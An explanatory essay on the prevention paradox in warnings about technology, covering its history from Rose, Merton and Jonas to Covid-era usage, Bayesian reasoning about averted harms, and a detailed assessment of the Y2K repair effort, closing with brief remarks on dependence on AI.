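# The prevention paradox in warnings about technology

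## What the prevention paradox is and what a quiet outcome proves

The prevention paradox, which some writers call the preparedness paradox, is the tendency of successful prevention to make a danger look as if it had never been serious. The usual example is the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent heavily on finding and repairing the fault, and very little broke. By the end of the following decade, Y2K was remembered as an overblown hoax, according to Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, an essay by someone who had worked in technical support for an internet provider in the run-up to the date. The essayist wondered how anyone would know, since the "symptoms of an overblown response and a successful response are exceedingly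 similar."

A quiet outcome is one in which the feared harm does not occur, for whatever reason. An uneventful New Year could mean that the repairs worked or that there was little to repair. Telling these apart requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the warning and the response to it, which nobody can observe. Arguments over past warnings about technology are largely about how much a quiet outcome can prove.

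### Rose's paradox and the pandemic one

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, originally used the phrase in a different sense. Writing about heart disease in 1981, and again in 1985, he used it to mean that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Seat belts, for example, save many lives across a country, but most people who wear one every day for fifty years would have come to no harm without it. A 2026 paper on drug prevention, *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, still uses the term this way and adds that a measure can win only weak public support if it asks many people to change their habits to prevent comparatively few cases.

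Rose's prevention paradox is about how the benefit of a measure is spread across people, and it holds even when everyone agrees that the measure works. The newer prevention paradox is about what people infer when no harm occurs. The two overlap in Rose's observation that preventive medicine has few grateful patients because its successes are non-events.

The newer sense reached a wide public during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Christian Drosten* (Spinney, 2020), published in The Guardian on 26 April, is an interview with the Berlin virologist who had become the German government's go-to expert on the virus. In remarks that the health news site CodeBlue carried, Drosten said Germans did not understand why their shops had to shut, because they could see their hospitals coping and were not looking at New York or Spain. "This is the prevention paradox," he said, adding that many Germans now saw him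 as the "evil guy" crippling the economy. He was also getting death threats. The restrictions were still in force when he spoke, so the paradox can set in while a response is under way.

*Mechanics of pandemics* (2026) explains why everyday experience misleads people in this situation. If a disease puts many of its victims in intensive care and hospitals have few intensive-care beds, even a low level of infection will fill them. A successful policy therefore has to keep infections lower still, and at that level hardly anyone knows a person who is ill. If, hypothetically, one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone with 150 acquaintances has about a 1.5% chance of knowing a case, so nearly everyone sees shops closed while their friends are healthy.

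A year later the term was common enough in Germany to attract a rebuttal. Welt's *Lockdown-Mythen* (2021) distinguished Rose's version from the pandemic one and objected to the pandemic usage. It argued that forecasters had made pompous predictions and then, when reality fell short of them, somewhat sheepishly invoked the paradox to explain the difference. This criticism is fair against anyone who offers the paradox as their whole argument, since a forecaster who was simply wrong could say the same thing.

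### Merton, Jonas and Tabarrok

The mechanism is much older than the name. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. In a footnote he named the reverse case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes what people do and therefore fails to come true. He did not develop the idea there, but referred readers to an article he had written in 1936. Others call such prophecies self-defeating predictions. The Communication Initiative's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation. Those warnings helped to spur the farm research that has made starvation on that scale unlikely.

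Merton contrasted such cases with astronomy. Forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas a forecast about a bank or a harvest reaches the people whose actions decide the result. He also noted that after a run on a solvent bank, whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. That ignores the rumour's part in causing the collapse, just as sceptics in the prevention paradox ignore the warning's part in preventing harm when they take a quiet outcome as proof that the warning was wrong.

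Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, based a moral argument on this in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). He wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, and that "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" because things had not turned out so badly. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the passage and compares Jonas with his biblical namesake Jonah, whose warning saved a city by moving its people to repent.

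Jonas defended alarmists and also argued that a prophecy of doom should take priority over a prophecy of bliss. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that he drew this practical rule from two premises, that the stakes of modern technology are enormous and that we are poor at predicting its effects. The rule also rests on his axiom that no one may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Since people feel little natural dread for descendants they will never meet, he thought they had a duty to imagine such calamities and let the thought move them, which he called the "heuristics of fear". Dinneen reports general agreement that Jonas's book laid the foundation of the precautionary principle, though Jonas never used that term. Precaution here means acting against a possible harm before its existence or size is established.

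The defence has limits. The axiom covers threats to humanity as a whole, so it gives no special standing to a warning about payroll software. Jonas also allowed that the imagined disasters serve as illustrations and need not be proofs. That makes it unfair to mock the alarmist, but it does not show whether the danger was real. If later events may not count against a prophecy of doom, they cannot count in its favour either.

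In 2025, the economist Alex Tabarrok gave the idea a third name in *The Prophet's Paradox*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that when people heed a prophet before an event, they give the prophet less credit afterward. People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but would have given him little credit for missing it. Tabarrok's other example came from a critic of his work on pandemics, who had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated. Tabarrok replied that the disaster did not happen partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. He expects the public to mistake good management for overreaction and trust the next alarm less. This would be one route to the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones seemed false.

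His formula does not hold in every case. Tabarrok himself notes that people often call the Montreal Protocol the world's most successful international agreement, which is a kind of credit. A prophet who is believed loses credit only when the belief leads to action, the action works, and the audience never learns what harm it prevented.

### The possible fates of a warning

Success and error do not exhaust what can become of a warning. The table lists five fates, with the counterfactual in the last column.

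| Fate | Response | What people see | What would have happened with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averted harm | Effective | Quiet outcome | The harm |
| Partly averted harm | Late, incomplete or only partly effective | Some harm | Worse harm |
| False alarm | Any, or none | Quiet outcome | Quiet outcome |
| Ignored warning | None, or inadequate | The harm | The harm |
| Untested warning | Any, or none | Nothing yet, because the technology or condition has not come about | Unknown |

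Averted harm and a false alarm differ only in what would have happened without preventive action, which nobody can observe. People often mistake an untested warning for a false alarm too, because in both cases years pass without the predicted harm. But if a warning is about a machine that nobody has built, events have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

Calling a warning a false alarm is a claim about what would have happened if nobody had acted on it, and doesn't by itself imply that anyone was at fault. Quiet Babylon illustrates this with an example from American football. In the 2010 Super Bowl, the coach of the New Orleans Saints ordered an onside kick, a surprise play that works about 60% of the time when opponents do not expect it. The kick worked, and commentators praised his nerve. If it had failed, they would probably have called him reckless, though the odds when he made the decision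 would have been the same. Similarly, a warning about a danger with a one-in-three chance of striking will be a false alarm two times in three, and people may still have been right to act on it.

A warning can also be right that a danger exists but wrong about its size. Suppose experts predict £100 billion of damage, when the true figure without a response would have been £10 billion. People spend £8 billion and prevent that damage, but £2 billion of well-chosen repairs would have been enough. The forecast was ten times too high and the response cost four times what it needed to, but the response was still worth having because it cost less than the damage it prevented. The facts would support both someone who remembers the episode as a success and someone who remembers it as an overreaction.

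### How much a quiet outcome changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much we can conclude from a quiet outcome. For example, a danger might initially have a 50% probability of being real. If it is real, it is certain to strike if nobody responds, and the response prevents the harm 80% of the time.

Picture 1,000 copies of this situation. In 500 of them the danger is real, and the response stops it in 400 and fails in 100. In the other 500 there was never any danger, so all 500 are quiet. That makes 900 quiet copies, and in 400 of them the danger was real:

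P(danger real, given a quiet outcome) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%

The quiet outcome lowers the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 44%. If nobody had responded, all 500 real dangers would have struck, so a quiet outcome would have lowered the probability to zero. A sceptic who treats a quiet outcome after a large response as a refutation of the warning is reasoning as if nobody had responded.

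A quiet outcome is weaker evidence about whether the danger was real when the response was more effective. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the danger was real. If the response works half the time, a quiet outcome lowers that probability to 33%. If it works 95% of the time, the probability falls only to 49%. If it always works, the probability stays at 50%, so the people who did the most thorough job cannot point to the quiet outcome as evidence that their work was needed.

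By the same arithmetic, a quiet outcome under these assumptions can lower the probability that the danger was real or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it. The people who gave the warning are therefore wrong to argue that "nothing happened, so the danger was real and we stopped it."

The example is generous to both sides in assuming that a real danger always strikes when nobody responds, since many dangers might not. Suppose instead that a real danger strikes half the time without a response, and keep the other figures. Of the 500 copies with a real danger, 250 would have been quiet anyway, and the response prevents harm in another 200. There are now 950 quiet copies. The danger was real in 450 of them (47%), but the response averted harm in only 200 (21%), so "the danger was real" and "the response saved us" are now separate claims with quite different probabilities. If nobody responds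 and nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real now drops only to 33%, rather than to zero as before.

The starting estimate of 50% is a placeholder. In practice, people often start from a base rate, which is the share of cases in a comparison group that turned out a given way. The choice of that group, called the reference class, can matter more than anything in the calculation above.

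### Tiger repellent, and how to tell the explanations apart

In an old joke, a man sells tiger repellent in New York City and cites the absence of tigers as proof that it works. Quiet Babylon compares this with vaccination programmes, whose defenders can make the same argument and be right. The worry is that "we prevented it" can be used to justify any expense, because people can say it after every quiet outcome. Welt made a similar complaint against the pandemic forecasters.

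The joke is funny because a tiger in Manhattan was so unlikely to begin with. If the chance of one was one in a million before the sale, a month without tigers leaves it at one in a million or lower, however good the repellent is. The salesman's only evidence of tigers is that none appeared. The calculation also leaves out expense, so someone could prove that a danger was real and still have paid far too much to remove it.

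Someone defending a response therefore needs evidence besides the quiet outcome, and that evidence may raise or lower the odds that the danger was real. After the quiet outcome in the first example, those odds are 0.8 to 1. If engineers had found serious faults beforehand, and such findings are four times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds rise to 3.2 to 1, a probability of about 76%. If instead places that took no precautions also stayed quiet, and this is only a tenth as likely when the danger is real, the odds fall to 0.08 to 1, or about 7%. The multipliers are invented, but they show how easily independent evidence can outweigh the outcome itself. Four kinds of such evidence recur in disputes over past warnings.

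**Places that did not respond.** Drosten used New York and Spain, which the virus had hit much harder, to show what could have happened in Germany without its precautions. Such comparisons can mislead. Business Insider, reporting his remarks, compared 5,976 deaths in Germany with 54,877 in the United States, about nine times as many. The United States has about four times as many people, so its deaths per head were a little over twice Germany's. The outlet also noted that observers largely credited Germany's early and extensive testing, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the shops had to close. Places that respond usually differ in other ways from places that do not, and a place that did nothing may have benefited from its neighbours' precautions, which can make a real danger look like a false alarm.

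An engineer can find faults by setting the clock forward on a copy of a computer system and watching what fails. This is about as direct as evidence of a danger gets, because the engineer sees the failure happen. But a list of faults does not show how serious each one is. A fault that crashes a test machine might have lost a company a week's business or taken up ten minutes of a technician's time. People paid to find faults also have a reason to count trivial ones. *Averting Disaster* describes a colleague who made good money on the side as a Y2K consultant, though its author never found out what the work was.

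When harm follows from chemistry or physics, scientists can calculate what would have happened if people had carried on as before. The result can be trusted to the extent that the same model reproduces what did happen, including measurements its builders did not use to tune it. Models that include human behaviour are less reliable. Many people stay at home when a disease spreads, even without an order, so a model that leaves this out will overestimate the harm that a stay-at-home order prevented.

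When a danger arrives slowly, some harm can occur before the response takes effect, and that harm helps show whether the warning was right. If the damage grew along with its supposed cause, then slowed or reversed after people removed the cause, with about the delay that the mechanism implies, it is hard to believe the warning was a false alarm. The rival explanation is that the damage would have peaked without help, as epidemics and panics sometimes do, so the timing has to match the remedy closely. A danger that arrives everywhere on a single date leaves much less of this evidence, so the argument has to rely more on tests and on comparisons between places.

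## The Year 2000 computer problem

Before 1 January 2000, engineers testing systems found faults that could have stopped reactors and factories. Later comparisons showed that many countries and firms that had done little to prepare suffered no serious harm, so any assessment of the repair effort has to account for both findings.

### The fault and the early warnings

Zachary Loeb explains the fault with a subtraction in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council. In 1999, a program could find the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99, which correctly gives 49. In 2000, the same program would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. It might then keep running, store the wrong number and pass it to other systems, or stop working. Loeb adds that it was nearly impossible to predict which of these a given system would do.

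The error could occur whenever a span of years crossed from one century into another. In 1992, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds, because she was born in "88" and 92 − 88 = 4. Martyn Thomas's lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) includes her story and is one of the fullest accounts of the Y2K problem by someone who worked on it. Thomas ran the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he had both close knowledge and a professional stake. He explains that engineers also had to look for related faults. Some personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980, and some programs used "99" in the year field to mark the last record in a file. Others left out 29 February 2000, because their programmers knew that century years are usually not leap years but didn't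 know that those divisible by 400 are.

Programmers in the 1960s had good reason to shorten years to two digits, because they often kept data on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was expensive. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2K* estimates that leaving out the "19" reduced the total amount of stored data by about 1%, which was worthwhile at the prices of the time. The practice continued after storage became cheaper because new programs had to exchange data with old ones, and because few programmers expected their work to last. American standards also allowed it. A federal standard of 1968 specified six-digit dates, and a national one of 1971 permitted a shortened year where the century was implied.

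Robert Bemer, an American programmer who helped create COBOL, the language of much of the affected code, objected early to two-digit years. According to a timeline in Time, he and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960, but in 1967 the National Bureau of Standards gave in to Pentagon pressure and kept two digits. In 1971 Bemer wrote in the Honeywell Computer Journal that two-digit years called for "extreme caution". In 1979 he warned in the magazine Interface Age that a program using them "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". Loeb, who quotes both articles, remarks that "extreme" is the closest the 1971 article comes to hyperbole. *Programming Paradigms*, in Dr. Dobb's, reported that Bemer eventually came out of retirement to create a repair product, but a commercial motive in the 1990s can hardly explain a warning from 1971.

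Other early warnings were made inside companies and ignored. In *The Millennium Bug*, Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working for a British bank in 1986 when his manager noticed that its new accounting software used two-digit years. The manager warned that the software would start to fail in 1999, when 180-day deposits began to run past the end of the century. The directors had already approved the system and refused to consider objections, so the manager resigned. The bank later spent a fortune on the repair. Some of the cost of Y2K therefore came from ignoring people who had raised the problem when it was cheap to fix.

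### How the repair worked

Repair projects began with an inventory, because organisations had to identify their systems before they could fix them. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once spoke to 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had kept undocumented changes in their own directories and then left for better-paid jobs.

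Programmers then had two main ways of correcting the code. Date expansion rewrote every year with four digits, in both the programs and the stored data. It left no ambiguity but was expensive, because every system that exchanged dates with the corrected one had to change too. Windowing left the data alone and added a rule to the program for inferring the century. A program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would then calculate the age of the person born in 1950 as 2000 − 1950, or 50.

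Windowing was cheaper, but two linked systems had to use the same dividing year. If one divided at 20 and the other at 30, the first would read "25" as 1925 and the second as 2025. Windowing also worked only for a limited time. The program in the example would have read "20" as 1920 when 2020 came. Many companies avoided the choice by buying new systems. Thomas says suppliers and consultants liked to recommend this because it earned them more.

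After correcting a system, engineers moved its clock forward and tested it, first alone and then with the systems it exchanged data with. Britain's air traffic control service began reviewing some 700 items of equipment in May 1996 and planned its integration tests for the winter of 1998–99, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1997). Organisations also wrote contingency plans for problems the tests might miss. On New Year's Eve 1999, the US emergency agency had about 800 people on duty, and many companies kept extra staff ready to run equipment by hand.

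Sharing results would have saved much of this work, but the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in 1999 that companies disclosed as little as possible because they feared lawsuits and losing ground to competitors. Anderson found that British hospitals each had to write to the same equipment makers, and all received the same evasive replies.

International cooperation started late. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, estimated that half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries attended the June 1999 meeting, and nearly all had a serious national programme by then. Between the two meetings, the UN and the World Bank set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which passed methods and test results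 between governments. According to its final report (2000), experts in 1996 put the cost of repair at $1 to $2 per line of business code and expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as skilled programmers grew scarce. Instead, it fell to a few pennies because automated tools became good at finding and correcting dates.

### What it cost

Nobody knows the total cost of the repairs, because organisations had no agreed way of counting it and many just assumed one dollar per line of code. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gathers most of the estimates below, including those of two market research firms, Gartner and the International Data Corporation (IDC).

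| Whose spending | Estimate | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States, public and private | about $100 billion | Department of Commerce |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| Private sector worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
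| Worldwide | $320 billion | IDC |
| Worldwide | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending and calls it poorly evidenced. The totals also include purchases that companies would have made anyway a few years later, as the Department of Commerce pointed out at the time.

### Faults found in testing

Some tests that Thomas describes had alarming results. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant in 1997 and found that the security system would let nobody in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired back at an attacker. Thomas's evidence varies in quality. He took the Swedish case from a website, but his own consultants told him about an error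 on BP's oil platforms. BP said that this error had justified its entire programme.

Testing at the food company Kraft shows why finding such faults cost so much. Kraft tested 832 of the small controllers that run factory machinery. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a date fault, which is fewer than one in 200 of all the controllers tested. Kraft still classed all 832 as critical because a production line that nobody can monitor might undercook food. It could not find the three faulty controllers without checking the rest.

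Fear about embedded systems, the chips built into equipment, had driven the darkest forecasts, but testing sharply lowered the projected failure rate. According to the Senate committee, analysts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999 they expected 0.001% to fail. A British government estimate put the number of embedded systems in the world at around 7 billion, so the revision amounted to a drop from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that "failure" in power and telephone equipment often meant that managers lost some information while the service continued.

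Anderson's evidence is the most useful to a sceptic because he published it three weeks before 1 January 2000. He sat on the Y2K committee of Cambridge University, whose hundred-odd departments and thirty or so colleges resembled a collection of small businesses, including hotels, clinics, laboratories and a unit that flew aircraft. The departments listed and checked their systems, replaced some, such as radiation counters and burglar alarms, and installed manufacturers' fixes on others. Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university's business if everyone had ignored them until January. For example, if an electronic door system had failed, a locksmith could have fitted an ordinary lock in half an hour.

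### The failures that did occur

Computers did fail on and after 1 January 2000. The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported problems and judged that none had caused serious disruption. A bank fault caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas attributes to a botched repair. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) adds that all 18 of the Hong Kong police's breath-testing machines stopped giving results. The Center also issued a worldwide alert about kidney dialysis machines whose automatic disinfection had failed, though it knew of no injuries.

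The lists may include incidents that Y2K did not cause and omit some that it did. The Senate committee could not verify its examples or be sure that Y2K had caused each one. It also noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents while news services were reporting some. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but his source is a news page that is no longer online. For nuclear plants, the committee lists mostly minor faults in non-safety systems, though one Ukrainian plant lost 45% of its output.

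The most harmful failure in these accounts came to light after the official reports. In January 2000, PathLAN, a computer system used by nine British hospitals, began miscalculating pregnant women's dates of birth. Because a woman's age affects the estimated risk of Down's syndrome, more than 150 women received wrong test results. Some high-risk women were told that they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, nobody recognised the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

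### The case that most of the money was wasted

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) makes the fullest argument that the response was a mistake. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had said much the same in newspaper articles in 1999, before the outcome was known. He accepts that the repair work prevented some relatively minor problems and brought some side benefits, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was unproductive or misdirected.

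He argued that software had always been full of errors and that organisations had learned to work around them. Where failure was intolerable, engineers built in independent backups or made equipment fail safely, such as railway crossing barriers that drop if the power goes off. Date calculations were notoriously error-prone, so a competent designer would not let anything vital depend on one. Every leap year since the 1960s must have produced wrong dates, and nobody had thought the results worth reporting.

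Quiggin also argued that failures should have started well before the end of 1999, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999 and payroll and accounting programs process future dates. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

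This is the weakest step in his argument. If a year passes with no failures, the underlying average could still be as high as three a year (at 95% confidence), so the next year could bring about six. Many of the systems that met the date early had also been repaired, so 1999 did not test uncorrected software. And in December 1999, HSBC card machines that looked four working days ahead rejected valid cards across Britain. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

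Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and late that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italians worked only on critical systems, and most experts thought even that work inadequate. Quiggin says Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some countries. Nothing much happened in any of these countries. Small firms and schools that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems.

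Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have adopted "fix on failure", which means waiting for a system to go wrong and then repairing it. He makes an exception for the few systems that a business could not do without, even briefly.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if it saved money, but could lose their career if something broke. Checking everything was safe either way, because if nothing broke, the manager could call the work a success. The risk of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, particularly in the United States, where a jury would have had little sympathy for a company that knew about the fault and left it alone. He thinks this helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, which share news and a tradition of such lawsuits.

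### Replies to the comparison

Defenders of the repair offered four explanations of why unprepared places fared so well.

Countries that did little to prepare may have had few problems because they depended less on computers. The Senate committee noted that the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets. Quiggin grants that this might explain the experience of very poor countries, but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to account for such differences by dividing each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many digital systems it had. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. By this measure, Italy did prepare, spending about half as much as the United States.

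The index covers only 1999, by which time American companies had been working on the problem for years. IDC, which supplied the spending figures, put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 a line. If Italians spent little before 1999, Americans spent about eight times as much per line. Across all 50 countries, the index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Lower dependence on computers could explain only part of that gap, because the index already accounts for the number of systems.

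The Center's list of failures does support the defenders in poorer countries. A power station in Kazakhstan could not afford to replace its faulty computers, so its staff ran it by hand, controlling 250 devices at each generating unit. Customs officers in Rwanda and Grenada went back to manual procedures. The fault affected these places just as predicted, and people coped because they could still work without the computers, which would have been much harder at a credit-card network.

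Those who did little to prepare benefited from other people's repairs. A supplier who corrects a program can send the correction to every customer, including those who never asked. Multinational companies also repaired their foreign branches and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Anderson's survey supports this explanation more than his conclusion suggests. All of Cambridge's expensive equipment with a Y2K fault, such as its magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed if the makers had not delivered corrections in time. He thought the makers had acted because customers would otherwise have sued them. Their corrections were part of the reason the university could safely have done little itself.

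Quiggin responds that inherited repairs cannot explain much if, as the official account claimed, safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't copy other countries' repairs if copying worked so well for Italy. The Center's answer was that the countries that started early depended most on computers and could not risk waiting. Somebody also had to do the testing that showed how few devices were dangerous. These points defend the Americans well but Australia less well, since it could have waited for the American results before working on minor systems. Still, anyone who decided to wait in 1996 would have been going against the forecast that repairs would soon cost more than twice as much.

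The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how much other countries did in the last two months of 1999, using cheap tools and others' experience. Some countries set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Both things happened, but the committee offered them to explain a result that it admitted was "somewhat surprising". The sceptics had predicted that result, contrary to the travel warnings. The Center did better than the committee. It had expected few serious disruptions since September 1999 and, as E-Commerce Times reported before the date, thought that the combined effect of the errors would be "moderate".

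President Clinton's Y2K council noted that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K failures before 2000, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. Some people took this to show how common the fault was. The council believed it also showed that companies could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anyone. To Quiggin, it obviously implies that waiting for systems to fail and then fixing them had worked for most small businesses.

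He is right about obvious failures, such as a dead cash register. But in the PathLAN error, the computer kept producing plausible results, so no breakdown prompted a repair. His exception for critical systems also works only if someone knows which systems are critical. According to the Senate committee, the US Department of Defense did not know before Y2K how many it had, so even his cheaper policy would have had to begin with an inventory.

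### Three claims that need different evidence

The Y2K fault was real. Engineers reproduced it on demand by setting computer clocks forward, and it affected uncorrected machines in places as far apart as Kazakhstan and Delaware.

The repair probably also prevented serious disruption, though this is less certain. The best evidence concerns large organisations whose work consists of date calculations, such as banks, insurers and benefit offices. The International Y2K Cooperation Center said many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs, and Anderson's manager had described in 1986 how a bank's accounts would fail, one type of deposit after another. Quiggin has come to accept much of this. Replying in *Y2K* to readers of a piece written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agreed that for programmers at big organisations with critical systems the problem was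 "a big deal" and the repair a success. The evidence does not support the larger claim that civilisation would have broken down. Power grids and telephone networks turned out to depend on dates much less than people had feared, and to tolerate faults better.

It is much harder to defend the claim that the whole expense was justified. The Senate committee thought it was, but based this on what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, when the projected failure rate for embedded chips was still at least two thousand times too high. Quiggin judges the spending by what people could have known by the middle of 1999. Both could be right about different parts of the spending, since a bank that rewrote its accounting code in 1997 and an office that checked its microwave ovens in late 1999 faced different decisions.

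Some Y2K spending was plainly wasteful. Thomas says some suppliers made customers upgrade by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. One Cambridge department tried to charge a new staffroom microwave to the Y2K budget. Anderson's local water company was spending about £30 million, while a similar one in the north of England spent around 1% of that, and he doubted that their systems were so different. The Senate committee's list of British failures does not mention a water company.

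Y2K repairs also caused problems. In one Florida county, new billing software installed to cope with Y2K sent 20,000 customers their bills a month late. An Australian utility ran out of money after its hurried replacement system could not issue accurate bills, and the state government had to rescue it. But the repairs also helped many companies learn for the first time what computer systems they owned and which suppliers they relied on.

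Nobody has calculated the total costs and benefits of this work. Australia's official account, which ran to 17 pages, estimated the cost of the country's programme at A$12 billion but did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin's judgement about "most" of the spending is not a measurement either, because he does not say how much went to the critical systems that he agrees needed repair. The fairest conclusion is that a core of the work was well worth doing and that a large but unknown share of the rest was not.

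### How sober and apocalyptic warnings merged

The people who predicted disaster were mostly not the people who ran the repairs. The most extreme predictions came from writers such as Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist who expected the bug to destroy modern society. Their followers used the phrase "The End Of The World As We Know It" so often that they shortened it to TEOTWAWKI. Government officials and most engineers said the problem was serious but people could fix it in time. In July 1998 President Clinton told the National Academy of Sciences that, with the right action, it would be the first challenge of the new century "successfully met".

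Anderson quantified his own warning that same month, giving a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain, 15% of lesser but still significant disruption, 60% of trouble arriving indirectly through business failures abroad, and 20% of no measurable economic damage. In 1996 he had bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because he thought chaos was possible. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he would bother to repair it.

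A quiet New Year refuted North, who had predicted collapse whatever people did. It could not refute a warning about what would happen if nobody acted. But the two sounded alike even at the time. Quiggin credits Koskinen, the American coordinator, with popularising the doomsday phrase. Shortly after the rollover Koskinen said that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as we knew it would have ended if people had done nothing more. When Thomas (1997) wrote a sober briefing for company directors about supply chains and product liability, he called it *Apocalypse When?*

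Commercial interests also encouraged exaggeration. The Independent reported in *A millennium meltdown?* that the founder of one new consultancy said he hoped to become a "millenniumaire". London Electricity complained that his firm was making claims about the utility's systems without having spoken to anyone there. Thomas concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated to make sales, but says some exaggeration was necessary to get people to act at all. Newspapers preferred alarming stories. Anderson's warnings in 1997 and 1998 received massive coverage, but journalists found his reassuring results boring.

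According to Quiggin, the prophets of doom helped officials before the date, because checking every system looked moderate compared with North's position. Officials could also dismiss people who favoured fixing systems only when they failed as the opposite extreme. After the date, the association with the prophets hurt officials, because the public had heard all the warnings as one and seen nothing happen. Quiggin's earlier working paper, *The Y2K scare* (2004), cites a survey of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers in which 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

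In *The Millennium Bug*, the programmer Nigel Williams (2013) writes that he and his colleagues dealt with the problem "with such success that many people still think it never existed". The World Today's *2000s* (2015) concedes that the scare "may have felt like a con" but credits it with refocusing IT in Britain. Quiggin suggests that programmers and small-business owners are each recalling their own experience accurately. Programmers at large organisations fixed many real faults, while the owner of a small business heard that ruin was coming, did nothing and had no problems.

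### Dependence as the lesson for AI

Loeb thinks jokes about doomsday have hidden what officials in the 1990s were worried about. At Congress's first hearing on Y2K, in 1996, several witnesses called it an infrastructure problem. Two years later, a presidential directive on protecting critical infrastructure warned that automated and interlinked information systems were creating "new vulnerabilities". The danger lay in computers that most people never saw. By then these helped run the electricity supply, the banks and the telephone network, so even people who had never used a computer depended on them.

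He says Y2K can prompt us to ask which dull technical choices, made now to save money, will cause trouble in thirty years, and what will happen when AI becomes part of banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry. He says we cannot learn from it whether AI will end the world. People without computers still depended on them in 1999, and people who refuse to use AI may likewise find that they depend on it.

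The comparison with Y2K is more useful for raising questions about dependence on AI than for predicting its effects. Y2K had a known cause, a fixed deadline and a remedy that programmers understood, while trouble from dependence on AI may have none of these. Dependence on computers also proved less dangerous in 2000 than many had feared. Failures did not cascade between systems, partly because the largest companies had repaired the links between them and partly because, as Thomas says, the systems were less tightly connected than people had believed. He warned in 2017 that this looseness was disappearing as companies removed spare capacity from their supply chains and more systems came to rely on the same software components and on the timing signal from GPS satellites.

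## Depletion of the ozone layer

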